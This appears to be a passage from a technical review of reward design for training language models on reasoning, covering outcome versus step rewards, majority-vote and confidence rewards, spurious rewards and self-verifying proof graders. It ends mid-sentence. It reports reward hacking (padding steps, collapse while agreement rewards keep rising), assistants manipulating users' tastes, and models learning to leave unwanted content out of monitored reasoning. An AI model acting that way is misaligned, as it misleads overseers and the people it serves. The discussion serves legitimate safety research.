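An experiment can favour steps because answers lack information or because the training algorithm makes poor use of them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that any gap probably comes from the algorithm. They consider solutions of H steps, each with a hidden reward, and a learner who sees only the total for each solution. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible. Let π_off be the policy that wrote the data and π a new policy whose expected reward the learner wants to estimate. With probability at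 least 1 − δ, the error of that estimate is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) √(C · log(|R| / δ) / |D|),

where |D| is the number of solutions and |R| the number of reward functions the learner considers. C measures coverage. For each combination of a situation and a next step, divide how often π reaches it by how often π_off did. C is the largest of these ratios.

Totals are enough for comparing solutions, even if a learner overrates one step and underrates another. Suppose that openings A and B lead to the same situation, and that either C₁ or C₂ can follow. If the learner overrates A by 0.3, it must underrate both C₁ and C₂ by 0.3 to get the totals right, and so it must also overrate B by 0.3. Every combination then has the right total, so the mistakes don't affect how the learner compares solutions. The proof extends this idea to many steps and to totals that match only approximately.

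The argument depends on different solutions passing through the same situation. Suppose each of ten steps offers two options, the data came from choosing at random, and the new policy always takes the better option. If earlier choices don't affect the situation, each of the new policy's choices is only twice as common as in the data, so C is 2. But for a language model, the situation is all the text so far, which includes every earlier choice. After the last step, that text is the whole solution, which random choices produce only once in 1,024 attempts, so C is 1,024. With 100 steps, C would be about 10³⁰.

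Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, when each token counts as a step, their condition amounts to covering whole solutions. The same C limits what a learner can do with step rewards, so process supervision still has no advantage under the theorem. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a realistic amount of data would be enough for either method.

The theorem also assumes that the dataset is fixed, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. The last assumption excludes cases where wrong steps lead to a right answer. If the feedback comes from an answer key, 350 + 58 = 408 earns a total of 1, the same as a sound calculation. A learner can match these totals perfectly with a reward for ending in 408. The theorem then guarantees that it can learn to reach 408, but not that it can learn that 17 × 20 isn't 350.

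Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards that come from rollouts. Math-Shepherd's soft label estimates the chance of success after a step, which is called a Q-function in reinforcement learning. If a policy received this estimate as a reward at every step, a solution with a 50% chance of success could earn another 0.5 for each useless step, such as "17 × 24 = 24 × 17". An advantage function measures the change in the chance of success, so a useless step earns nothing. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding advantages leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas rewarding Q-values can produce a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum total reward.

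A learner that chooses what to try next can need far more attempts if it sees only the total reward instead of a reward for each step. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals if some fixed distribution of data would cover all the policies it might try. But they also constructed a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown parameters. The number of attempts needed to learn it grows exponentially with d from totals, but only as d² with step rewards.

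Showing a learner complete solutions can also help. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a learner that must reproduce an expert's yes-or-no answers. If it sees the expert's full chains, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on their length. If it sees only the answers, the number can grow in proportion to the length, though for some classes of problem it hardly grows at all. This result applies more closely to the DeepMind imitator than to a PRM, because the learner copies correct chains instead of having its own graded. It also covers only the number of examples, not the work of labelling them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. Process supervision needs 12 judgments there, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict.

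### Mixing the two signals

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models (PRMs) bring back the opportunities for gaming that answer checks had removed. It proposes checking each step with a program instead of a learned scorer. This is practical only where the step's expected form can be specified in code.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a program to check steps on GSM8K, whose reference solutions include intermediate calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO. The process reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They tested each reward alone and three weighted mixtures of the two.

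| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers (%) | Valid chains, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 33.1 | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 | not reported |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 | not reported |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 | 10 |

Rewarding only steps produced the most right answers and the fewest valid reasoning chains. This contradicts the summary by Palandye and colleagues, which describes this model's reasoning as more valid. The model's chains were long and often inconsistent, even when they included the expected calculations. A small weight on the answer seems to have prevented this with little loss of accuracy. But Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, so the low score at a weight of 0.1 may be due to chance, and 45 chains is a small sample.

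The gain in accuracy may also have little to do with locating errors. The program reduced the step checks to one number per rollout, and GRPO applied that number to every token, including those in wrong steps. However, the process reward did give partial credit. If all five rollouts for a problem ended in the wrong answer, the model learned nothing from the outcome reward, but the process reward could still favour the rollout with the most matching calculations. The last of these calculations usually gives the answer, so even the "process-only" reward partly depended on the answer.

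Agrawal and colleagues use a PRM for the same purpose, but only for some groups of answers. Their method, VeriGate, runs ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers and uses step scores when every answer is wrong. Groups with no right answer are common. At the start of training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in every rollout on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and a full pass of GRPO through the data reduced this only to 39.9%.

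In these failed groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares that sum with the group's average. If the PRM starts to inflate every sum by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. But the comparison still favors padding. If a group has two rollouts, one with three steps and one with six, and every step scores 0.9, the average sum is 2.7. The first three steps of the longer rollout have sums of 5.4, 4.5 and 3.6, so training reinforces them, while no step of the shorter rollout is above the average.

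Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion one, but these are averages of relative improvements on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. On AIME, the larger model's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10%, a 50% relative gain that amounts to one more problem solved out of 30.

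The restriction mattered most. Removing it from VeriGate lowered the smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 41.6% to 34.0%, and accuracy with the product reward rose from 14.2% to 39.6% when the restriction was added. The answer check evidently kept the policy from drifting far towards text that merely got high scores from the PRM. VeriGate still has a weakness, because it relies on the PRM only for problems that the policy can't solve, and the PRM's scores were least accurate on hard problems.

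### The safety case for supervising steps

Some researchers prefer process supervision for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise process instead of outcomes. A measured outcome only approximates what people want, and a system trained hard on it may learn to raise the measure in ways nobody understands or would accept.

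Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. If training rewards total satisfaction over many conversations, it can favour nudging users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant might still change their tastes, but training would not reward earlier actions for that effect. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers developed this idea into a method called MONA, which rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of whether it seems sensible, but not for what happens afterwards. An early step that prepares a later exploit therefore gets no extra reward unless the overseer approves of that step.

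On this view, the safety benefit depends on how the overseer reaches a judgment. Math-Shepherd labels steps using the known answer, so it still rewards results. Its labels may help a policy learn without providing any of that benefit.

Lightman and colleagues hoped that developers would adopt process supervision because it was both safer and, in their tests, more accurate. But their evidence comes from ranking solutions to mathematics problems, and DeepSeek had less encouraging results when it tried process supervision in training. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case. Bad steps there tend to produce wrong answers, so rewarding steps and rewarding answers mostly favour the same solutions. When the reward comes from user ratings, by contrast, a model can score very well by manipulating the user.

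Approving steps also requires someone to understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a program can measure a layout's area and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert. If no expert can follow a step, an overseer has to either reject it and possibly lose a good idea, or trust it because of its results. This problem is close to LGS's worry about annotation, and it applies more strongly to process supervision than to answer checking, since a person can recognise a correct factorisation without following how a model found it.

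The overseer also sees only what the model writes, but much of the model's computation happens in its internal activations. Training that penalises unwanted content in the written reasoning can teach a model to leave that content out while continuing the behaviour it described, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

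## Can a model learn from agreement with itself?

Answer keys and step labels become scarce as problems get harder. Intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own outputs, need neither. They measure agreement between several rollouts, between the model's judgments of related statements, or between a response and the model's expectations, which amounts to measuring its confidence. In several early experiments, training on these rewards worked nearly as well as training on known answers, but longer training usually made the models worse.

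### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions it is about to face, without their answers. The policy samples several rollouts for a question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for the known correct answer. The reward for a rollout y is

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

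The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose eight rollouts for 17 × 24 give 418 five times, the correct answer 408 twice, and 714 once. The wrong answer 418 wins the vote, so GRPO gives each rollout that ends in 418 an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three −1.29. Training therefore discourages the two correct rollouts as strongly as the one that misread the question and answered 714.

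A wrong vote does less damage when the answers are scattered. For example, eight rollouts might give one correct answer, two identical wrong answers, and five other wrong answers that are all different. The answer with two votes wins and becomes the pseudo-label. The five rollouts with different wrong answers then get a reward of zero, as they would with an answer key, so five of the eight rewards are right even though the pseudo-label is wrong.

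Voting also lets a model train on questions that nobody has answered, including ones that another model has made up. In R-Zero, a 2025 system, one model proposes problems and a second attempts each one several times. The second model's most common answer is treated as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems challenging but also makes the votes less trustworthy. AlphaZero also generated its own training games, but the rules of the game determined who won.

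### Rewarding confidence

Voting works only if a program can compare the final answers. Other rewards use the probabilities that the policy assigns while writing. Self-certainty is

r(y) = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ),

where T is the number of tokens, πₜ is the policy's distribution over the next token, and U is a distribution that gives every token the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. A second reward uses entropy, H, which is highest when the policy is undecided:

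r(y) = −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ).

With a vocabulary of two tokens, a policy split 50–50 has a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy reward of −0.69. At 90–10, both rise, to 0.51 and −0.33, whether or not the more likely token is correct. A third reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a ten-token response gets 0.90 and a hundred-token response gets 0.37, so this reward favours short responses.

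In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 contest problems using three different rewards. One was based on an answer key, one on self-certainty, and the third, their own, favoured responses that would change the model's parameters least. The model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 67.1% with the answer key, 66.5% with self-certainty and 69.8% with their own reward.

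The low starting point makes these gains hard to interpret. Before training, the model solved 43.1% of the school word problems in GSM8K, while a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 67.9%. The larger model could probably already do many of the problems it failed, and training may mainly have taught it to present its answers properly.

### How voting sharpens a model's preferences

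He and colleagues worked out what majority voting does to a single problem. Their training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. If the votes stay fixed, the best policy for this objective multiplies the probability of each rollout by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rollouts with the winning answer have r = 1, and the rest have r = 0. If p is the total probability of the winning answer before a full update and p′ its probability afterwards, then

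p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

Each full update thus multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, this factor is about 2.72. Suppose that the most common answer is wrong and has probability 0.40, while the correct answer has 0.35:

| Full updates | Most common answer (wrong) | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
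| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the correct answer had started at 0.40 instead, its probability would have risen to 0.93 in the same way. This process, called sharpening, moves probability toward whichever answer was already most likely.

He et al. proved that p, the probability of the winning answer, converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises p by more than a negligible amount. In the limit, the rollouts that end in that answer keep their relative probabilities. Voting therefore does not favour sound reasoning over a chain that reaches the same answer by luck.

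In real training, each update moves the policy only part of the way before the next vote. To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four separate problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On one of them, the most common answer went from 12.7% of rollouts to 39.4% in ten steps and 99.8% in fifty. The most common answer never changed on any of the four. In another run, they reused one round of votes for 1,024 updates. The voting reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three contest benchmarks fell to zero.

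The assumption of a stable winner is weaker with the eight rollouts they normally used. In the example above, if the remaining 25% is spread over many different answers, the correct answer wins about 44% of eight-rollout votes, counting a tie as half a win. The first few votes could move training toward the correct answer or away from it, so the theorem better describes training once one answer has a clear lead.

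It also treats each problem in isolation, which real training does not do. *TTRL* reports that trained models can beat the majority vote that supplied their rewards. A study by He and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the same model specialised in mathematics, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. A majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the original model was right 50.8% of the time, while single attempts by the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. The trained model could not have done so well if its answer to every problem had settled on the initial majority answer.

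Training on some problems must therefore have changed the leading answers to others. He et al. observed this directly when they trained a model separately on each of six problems, with confidence as the reward. For each of the six, the highest-scoring rollout was usually wrong, yet the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The training helped on those two problems, though not necessarily by improving the model's reasoning.

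### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority vote matched or beat rewarding answers that agreed with the answer key on three contest benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the reward for agreement kept rising, which is reward hacking.

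Researchers varied four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination, and the settings mostly affected how soon. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Taking more rollouts per question made each vote statistically more reliable but made training collapse sooner. Training with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps, while training with eight lasted a full pass.

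The rewards failed in different ways. Models trained on majority votes or self-certainty declined gradually. Rewarding the product of token probabilities led to shorter and shorter responses, as expected, since each added token lowers the product. Entropy rewards led to repetitive text, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has written it several times.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

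Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but not with 512 or more. Stability did not depend on good pseudo-labels. When He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, the model grew more certain of those wrong answers, but its scores on AIME and another contest still improved. They suggest that with so few problems the model memorises a few isolated answers without changing how it reasons in general. This would make intrinsic rewards fairly safe for *TTRL*'s original purpose, adapting to a small set of test questions.

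The time a model takes to collapse may also predict how much it would gain from training on known answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting gained more from that training. He et al. recommend this as a test that takes little compute and needs no answer key, but it does need one, because their definition of collapse compares the voting rewards with the true ones.

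### Why more problems bring collapse

The sharpening theorem does not explain why 512 problems would be more dangerous than 32. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the difference to parameters that affect every problem at once, such as a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds that the policy gives to + on problem i are

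zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all the problems, and λ is the strength of its influence. Training changes uᵢ only when problem i comes up, so with N problems each one sharpens at a rate proportional to 1/N. It changes v at every step, however many problems there are.

If half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, their effects on v nearly cancel, but random sampling still leaves a slight imbalance. If that imbalance makes v a little too high, + wins a few more votes, which raises v further. Problems on which the model is undecided amplify this increase, and the others counteract it. In the simplest version, with three rollouts per vote, a problem counts as undecided when the probability of + is between 0.21 and 0.79. The amplification is strongest at 50%, the level of confidence that R-Zero's proposer targets.

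The outcome depends on which happens first: the problems settle on their own answers, or the shared bias overwhelms them. More problems mean slower settling and more time for the bias to grow. The critical number is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G measures how much the bias can grow before the problems settle. In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1, and with every problem starting at 62% for its preferred answer, collapse set in at about 536 problems. Halving λ would roughly quadruple that number. The majority was right on 80% of the problems at the start, so collapse did not require mostly wrong votes. Above N_c, the voting reward still went to nearly 1 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer.

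Ding then trained a small neural network to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The network never collapsed when it had no parameter that could push all its answers the same way. Adding a shared bias back made it collapse, and this happened more often as the bias got stronger. Ding also tried rewarding the network for keeping its two answers balanced, but it adopted a different rule unrelated to the sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

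This is good evidence that the mechanism can cause collapse, but it doesn't show that the mechanism explains the results for language models, which Ding did not test. Even for the small network, the predictions were right only 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that supposedly had almost no undecided problems collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined how wrong majority votes affect the training of Qwen3 language models. It compared training on known answers, on majority-vote pseudo-labels, and on the same pseudo-labels with the wrong ones masked, so that the model learned nothing from those problems. With ordinary pseudo-labels, performance showed the familiar rise and fall, and the accuracy of the labels declined steadily before performance dropped. Masking the wrong labels kept training stable.

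Masking fits Ding's account, because a shared bias can't reinforce itself through the votes it made wrong if those votes no longer count. But knowing which votes to mask requires an answer key. As a practical alternative, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which pseudo-labels were unreliable, then obtained known answers for 20% of the problems. This consistently beat *TTRL* and closed much of the gap with full supervision.

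Other remedies make it harder for an answer to win the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts an answer as correct only under strict conditions and labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, so a popular wrong answer does not always win.

### Why random rewards improved some models

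Training with an intrinsic reward can raise accuracy even if the reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 contest problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The known correct answer | 29.1 |
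| The original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A common answer that was known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about which rollouts are correct. Even when most of the rewarded rollouts are right, that alone can't help the model, because GRPO penalises rollouts whose reward is below the group's average, and most of those are right too.

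Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in how often this model writes code. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code and made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. This change alone would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy if responses with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, because that model was less accurate with code than with prose.

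Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards favour code because of GRPO's clip term, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of training. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 1, so the limit never stops it from rising. The limit does stop it from falling below 0.72. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so limiting only the falls makes common tokens slightly more common. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

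Other researchers dispute how much clipping explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy and doesn't supply a useful signal. Gupta and Joshi report evidence for another cause, that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

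These explanations can all be partly right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness, and uses them to test how accurate a model can become without that information. It trained checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model. With true rewards, the earliest checkpoints hardly improved, but later ones did. Some from the last stages also reached high accuracy with random rewards. The accuracy a model can reach with random rewards thus depends on what it learned in pretraining.

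Many claims of learning without labels come from work on Qwen models and older benchmarks, which weakens them. Shao and colleagues tried *TTRL* on ten models and found strong gains for the Qwen2.5 family but often none for the Llama and OLMo families. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards based on known answers did clearly better, and the other rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. The striking result from He and colleagues, 68.1% after training compared with 50.8% for a majority vote, came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. Random rewards had raised the same model's accuracy on that contest by 10.2 points, so only part of the improvement may be due to voting.

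A fair test of a label-free reward would compare it with random rewards, on several model families and on new problems. It would also need a strong baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined several reported gains, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt.

### Consistency among a model's judgments

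Agreement can also mean that a model's judgments of different statements fit together. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They trained a small probe on a model's internal activations. For each question, the probe reads a version answered "yes" and a version answered "no", and gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each is true. Training minimises

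(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. The formula uses no labels and doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so someone has to find that out separately. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many features besides truth satisfy the formula. For example, a probe that tracks what most people believe would be just as consistent.

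Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement in a method called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It looks for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from all the others. For examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α is a weight. A contradiction might be calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the result.

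They compared this with training on reference labels, using Llama 3 models:

| Task | Burns-style probe (%) | ICM (%) | Reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels for the last task came from crowdworkers, which may be why ICM could beat them. The objections to Qwen-based work apply less to these results, although Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks in pretraining.

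ICM can recover only concepts the model already has. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Another of their tests suggests that ICM recovers the model's own version of a concept, including its mistakes. Given labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, models did worse than with ICM's labels, presumably because ICM's errors fitted the model's existing understanding.

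Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 comparisons for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a commercial-grade reward model, which was not label-free.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that, among a class of methods for learning from few labels, using coherence, as measured by a pretrained model, gives the best worst-case guarantee. But it describes the whole process as semi-supervised, because the model was already pretrained on a great deal of human text. The outside information comes from that text, and ICM organises it without adding more.

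### What agreement is evidence of

A majority vote estimates which answer the model is most likely to give. More attempts improve that estimate, but they don't make the answer more likely to be true. On AIME 2024, the majority vote of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model was right 38.4% of the time with 32 attempts and 37.3% with 1,024.

Agreement is good evidence of truth when correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes lead to many. Two slips in a long calculation rarely produce the same wrong number, but a shared misreading of the question, or a false belief common in the pretraining text, can produce the same wrong answer every time. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers are the same. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer is not always the most frequent one, especially on complex reasoning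 tasks. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there was still no formal account, as of November 2026, of when majority-vote answers are reliable as training labels. To find out for a given model and type of question, a developer has to compare some of these answers with known ones.

LGS assumes that a model acting as grader contributes only what it already knows. This premise holds up fairly well here, but a model's usual answers can differ greatly from what it knows. An intrinsic reward can narrow that gap, for instance by making the model use its best method more often, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

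Agreement is also much less informative after a model has trained on it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions eight times each. On half of them, at least seven attempts agree, and the majority is right 90% of the time. On the other half, the votes are more divided, and the majority is right 50% of the time. If training then makes every vote unanimous without changing any majority answer, 700 of the 1,000 answers are still right, but a user can no longer tell from the votes which ones to doubt.

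## Can a model judge reasoning that has no answer key?

Neither an answer key nor a vote on final answers can separate a valid proof from an invalid one, so checking a proof requires reading its steps. Using a language model for this is appealing because it costs little to run, and because people often find it easier to check a solution than to produce one. If the same is true of models, a model could grade its own proofs and learn from the grades.

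### When is judging easier than solving?

Solving a large sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and block. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much language models benefit from this kind of difference between solving and checking. A model writes many solutions, a judge (the same model or a different one) scores them, and the low-scoring ones are thrown away. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining solutions minus the accuracy of all the solutions written.

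Suppose that a fraction p of the solutions to a problem are right, and that the judge accepts a fraction a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones. Then

gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p.

Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 32 right and 18 wrong solutions, so 64% of the accepted solutions are right, 24 percentage points more than in the original set. If the judge accepts 80% of both kinds, the percentage stays at 40%.

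Song and colleagues tested base models, which have only been pretrained, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on several tasks. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every size of Qwen2 model, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. This makes sense, because judging an answer draws on the same memory as giving one. For example, a model can't tell whether a stated birthday is right unless it knows the birthday.

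On school and contest mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under nearly any scoring method. Medium and large models had a modest positive gap when they wrote out their reasons before giving a score. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the gap was 2 to 2.5 points, and 3.7 when a solution had to pass three kinds of check. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew with the computing power used for pretraining.

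The largest Qwen2 model solved only 8.8% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, but filtering raised its accuracy to about 26%. The smaller Qwen2 models had a gap of roughly zero, which shows that a model can be bad at checking a task even when the rules for checking it are simple. Song and colleagues suspect that this is because pretraining text contains plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

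The gap widened when the judge was a more capable model and narrowed when the solver was, because a stronger solver's errors are harder to spot. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on solutions the models themselves had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The trained models also solved fewer problems when given many attempts, perhaps because the judge had rejected unusual but correct solutions.

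A positive gap doesn't require a judge that reads the reasoning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts a majority vote as a form of verification, and on three test sets the vote was right more often than a single attempt. The limits of voting described earlier also apply to that gap.

### Checking one's own work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examined whether models can improve their answers by criticising and revising them. It found that some of the reported gains came from using the known answers to decide when to stop revising. Without the answer key, revision tended to lower accuracy, because the models changed right answers to wrong ones. Kaya Stechly, working with Kambhampati's group, found a similar pattern in graph colouring and planning. Criticism from an exact checker improved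 GPT-4's solutions, but GPT-4's own criticism did not.

Those experiments used models that had not been trained to find their own errors, and the weakness persisted for some time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof-writing model that tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws in them. The model could repair a proof once the verifier pointed out the flaws, so its weakness was in finding them.

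After training, however, the model typically identified real gaps in its own proofs when it could not solve a problem. Shao and colleagues also had it attempt 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 32 times each. The proofs it rated highest scored well above the average, and the average rose as it revised them over up to seven rounds. A verifier from the same training process supplied these scores, so they are weaker evidence than human marks would be.

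He and colleagues tested whether a model can train on its own verdicts. They used Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 3 × 7 + 25. Two small Qwen3 base models trained on 4,000 of these puzzles, writing expressions and then judging whether each one was correct. Both reached higher accuracy than when they were rewarded for confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less reliable, apparently because the policy had started to exploit them, but their reliability recovered while the share of right answers kept rising.

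In this experiment, an exact program evaluated the expressions, supplied the reward in a comparison run, and measured the accuracy of the model's verdicts. The description is unclear about whether the program also contributed to the self-verification reward, but that reward was sometimes wrong, which suggests that it came from the model. He et al. class self-verification as an external reward and argue that the reliability of an arithmetic verifier doesn't change as the policy improves. This is true of the program, but not necessarily of a policy that judges itself, because training changes the judge too.

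The ability to follow instructions mattered a great deal. An instruction-trained version of the smaller model improved from above 60% to above 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them. Countdown is also a favourable case, since judging a solution takes a little arithmetic and doesn't require understanding an argument.

### Training a grader for proofs

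DeepSeekMath-V2 tackles proofs in English, where no program can evaluate the result. Its developers collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had a model write and revise proofs of them, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then used GRPO to train a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, the verifier's reward was

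1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as it kept to the required format. The verifier does not see a reference solution.

This reward depends on the score but not on the criticism, so a verifier could give a bad proof 0, invent the reason, and still earn the full reward, just as a solver can reach the right answer through wrong steps. The mathematicians therefore marked samples of the verifier's criticism, checking whether the faults existed and justified the score. The developers then trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict these marks, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the criticism, as marked by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Because the same meta-verifier shaped the training, some of the increase may come from criticism that it overrated.

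With the graders in place, the developers trained a prover to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. Let s now be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the prover's own score, and m the meta-verifier's mark for the assessment. The reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m.

For well-argued assessments, with m = 1, this gives:

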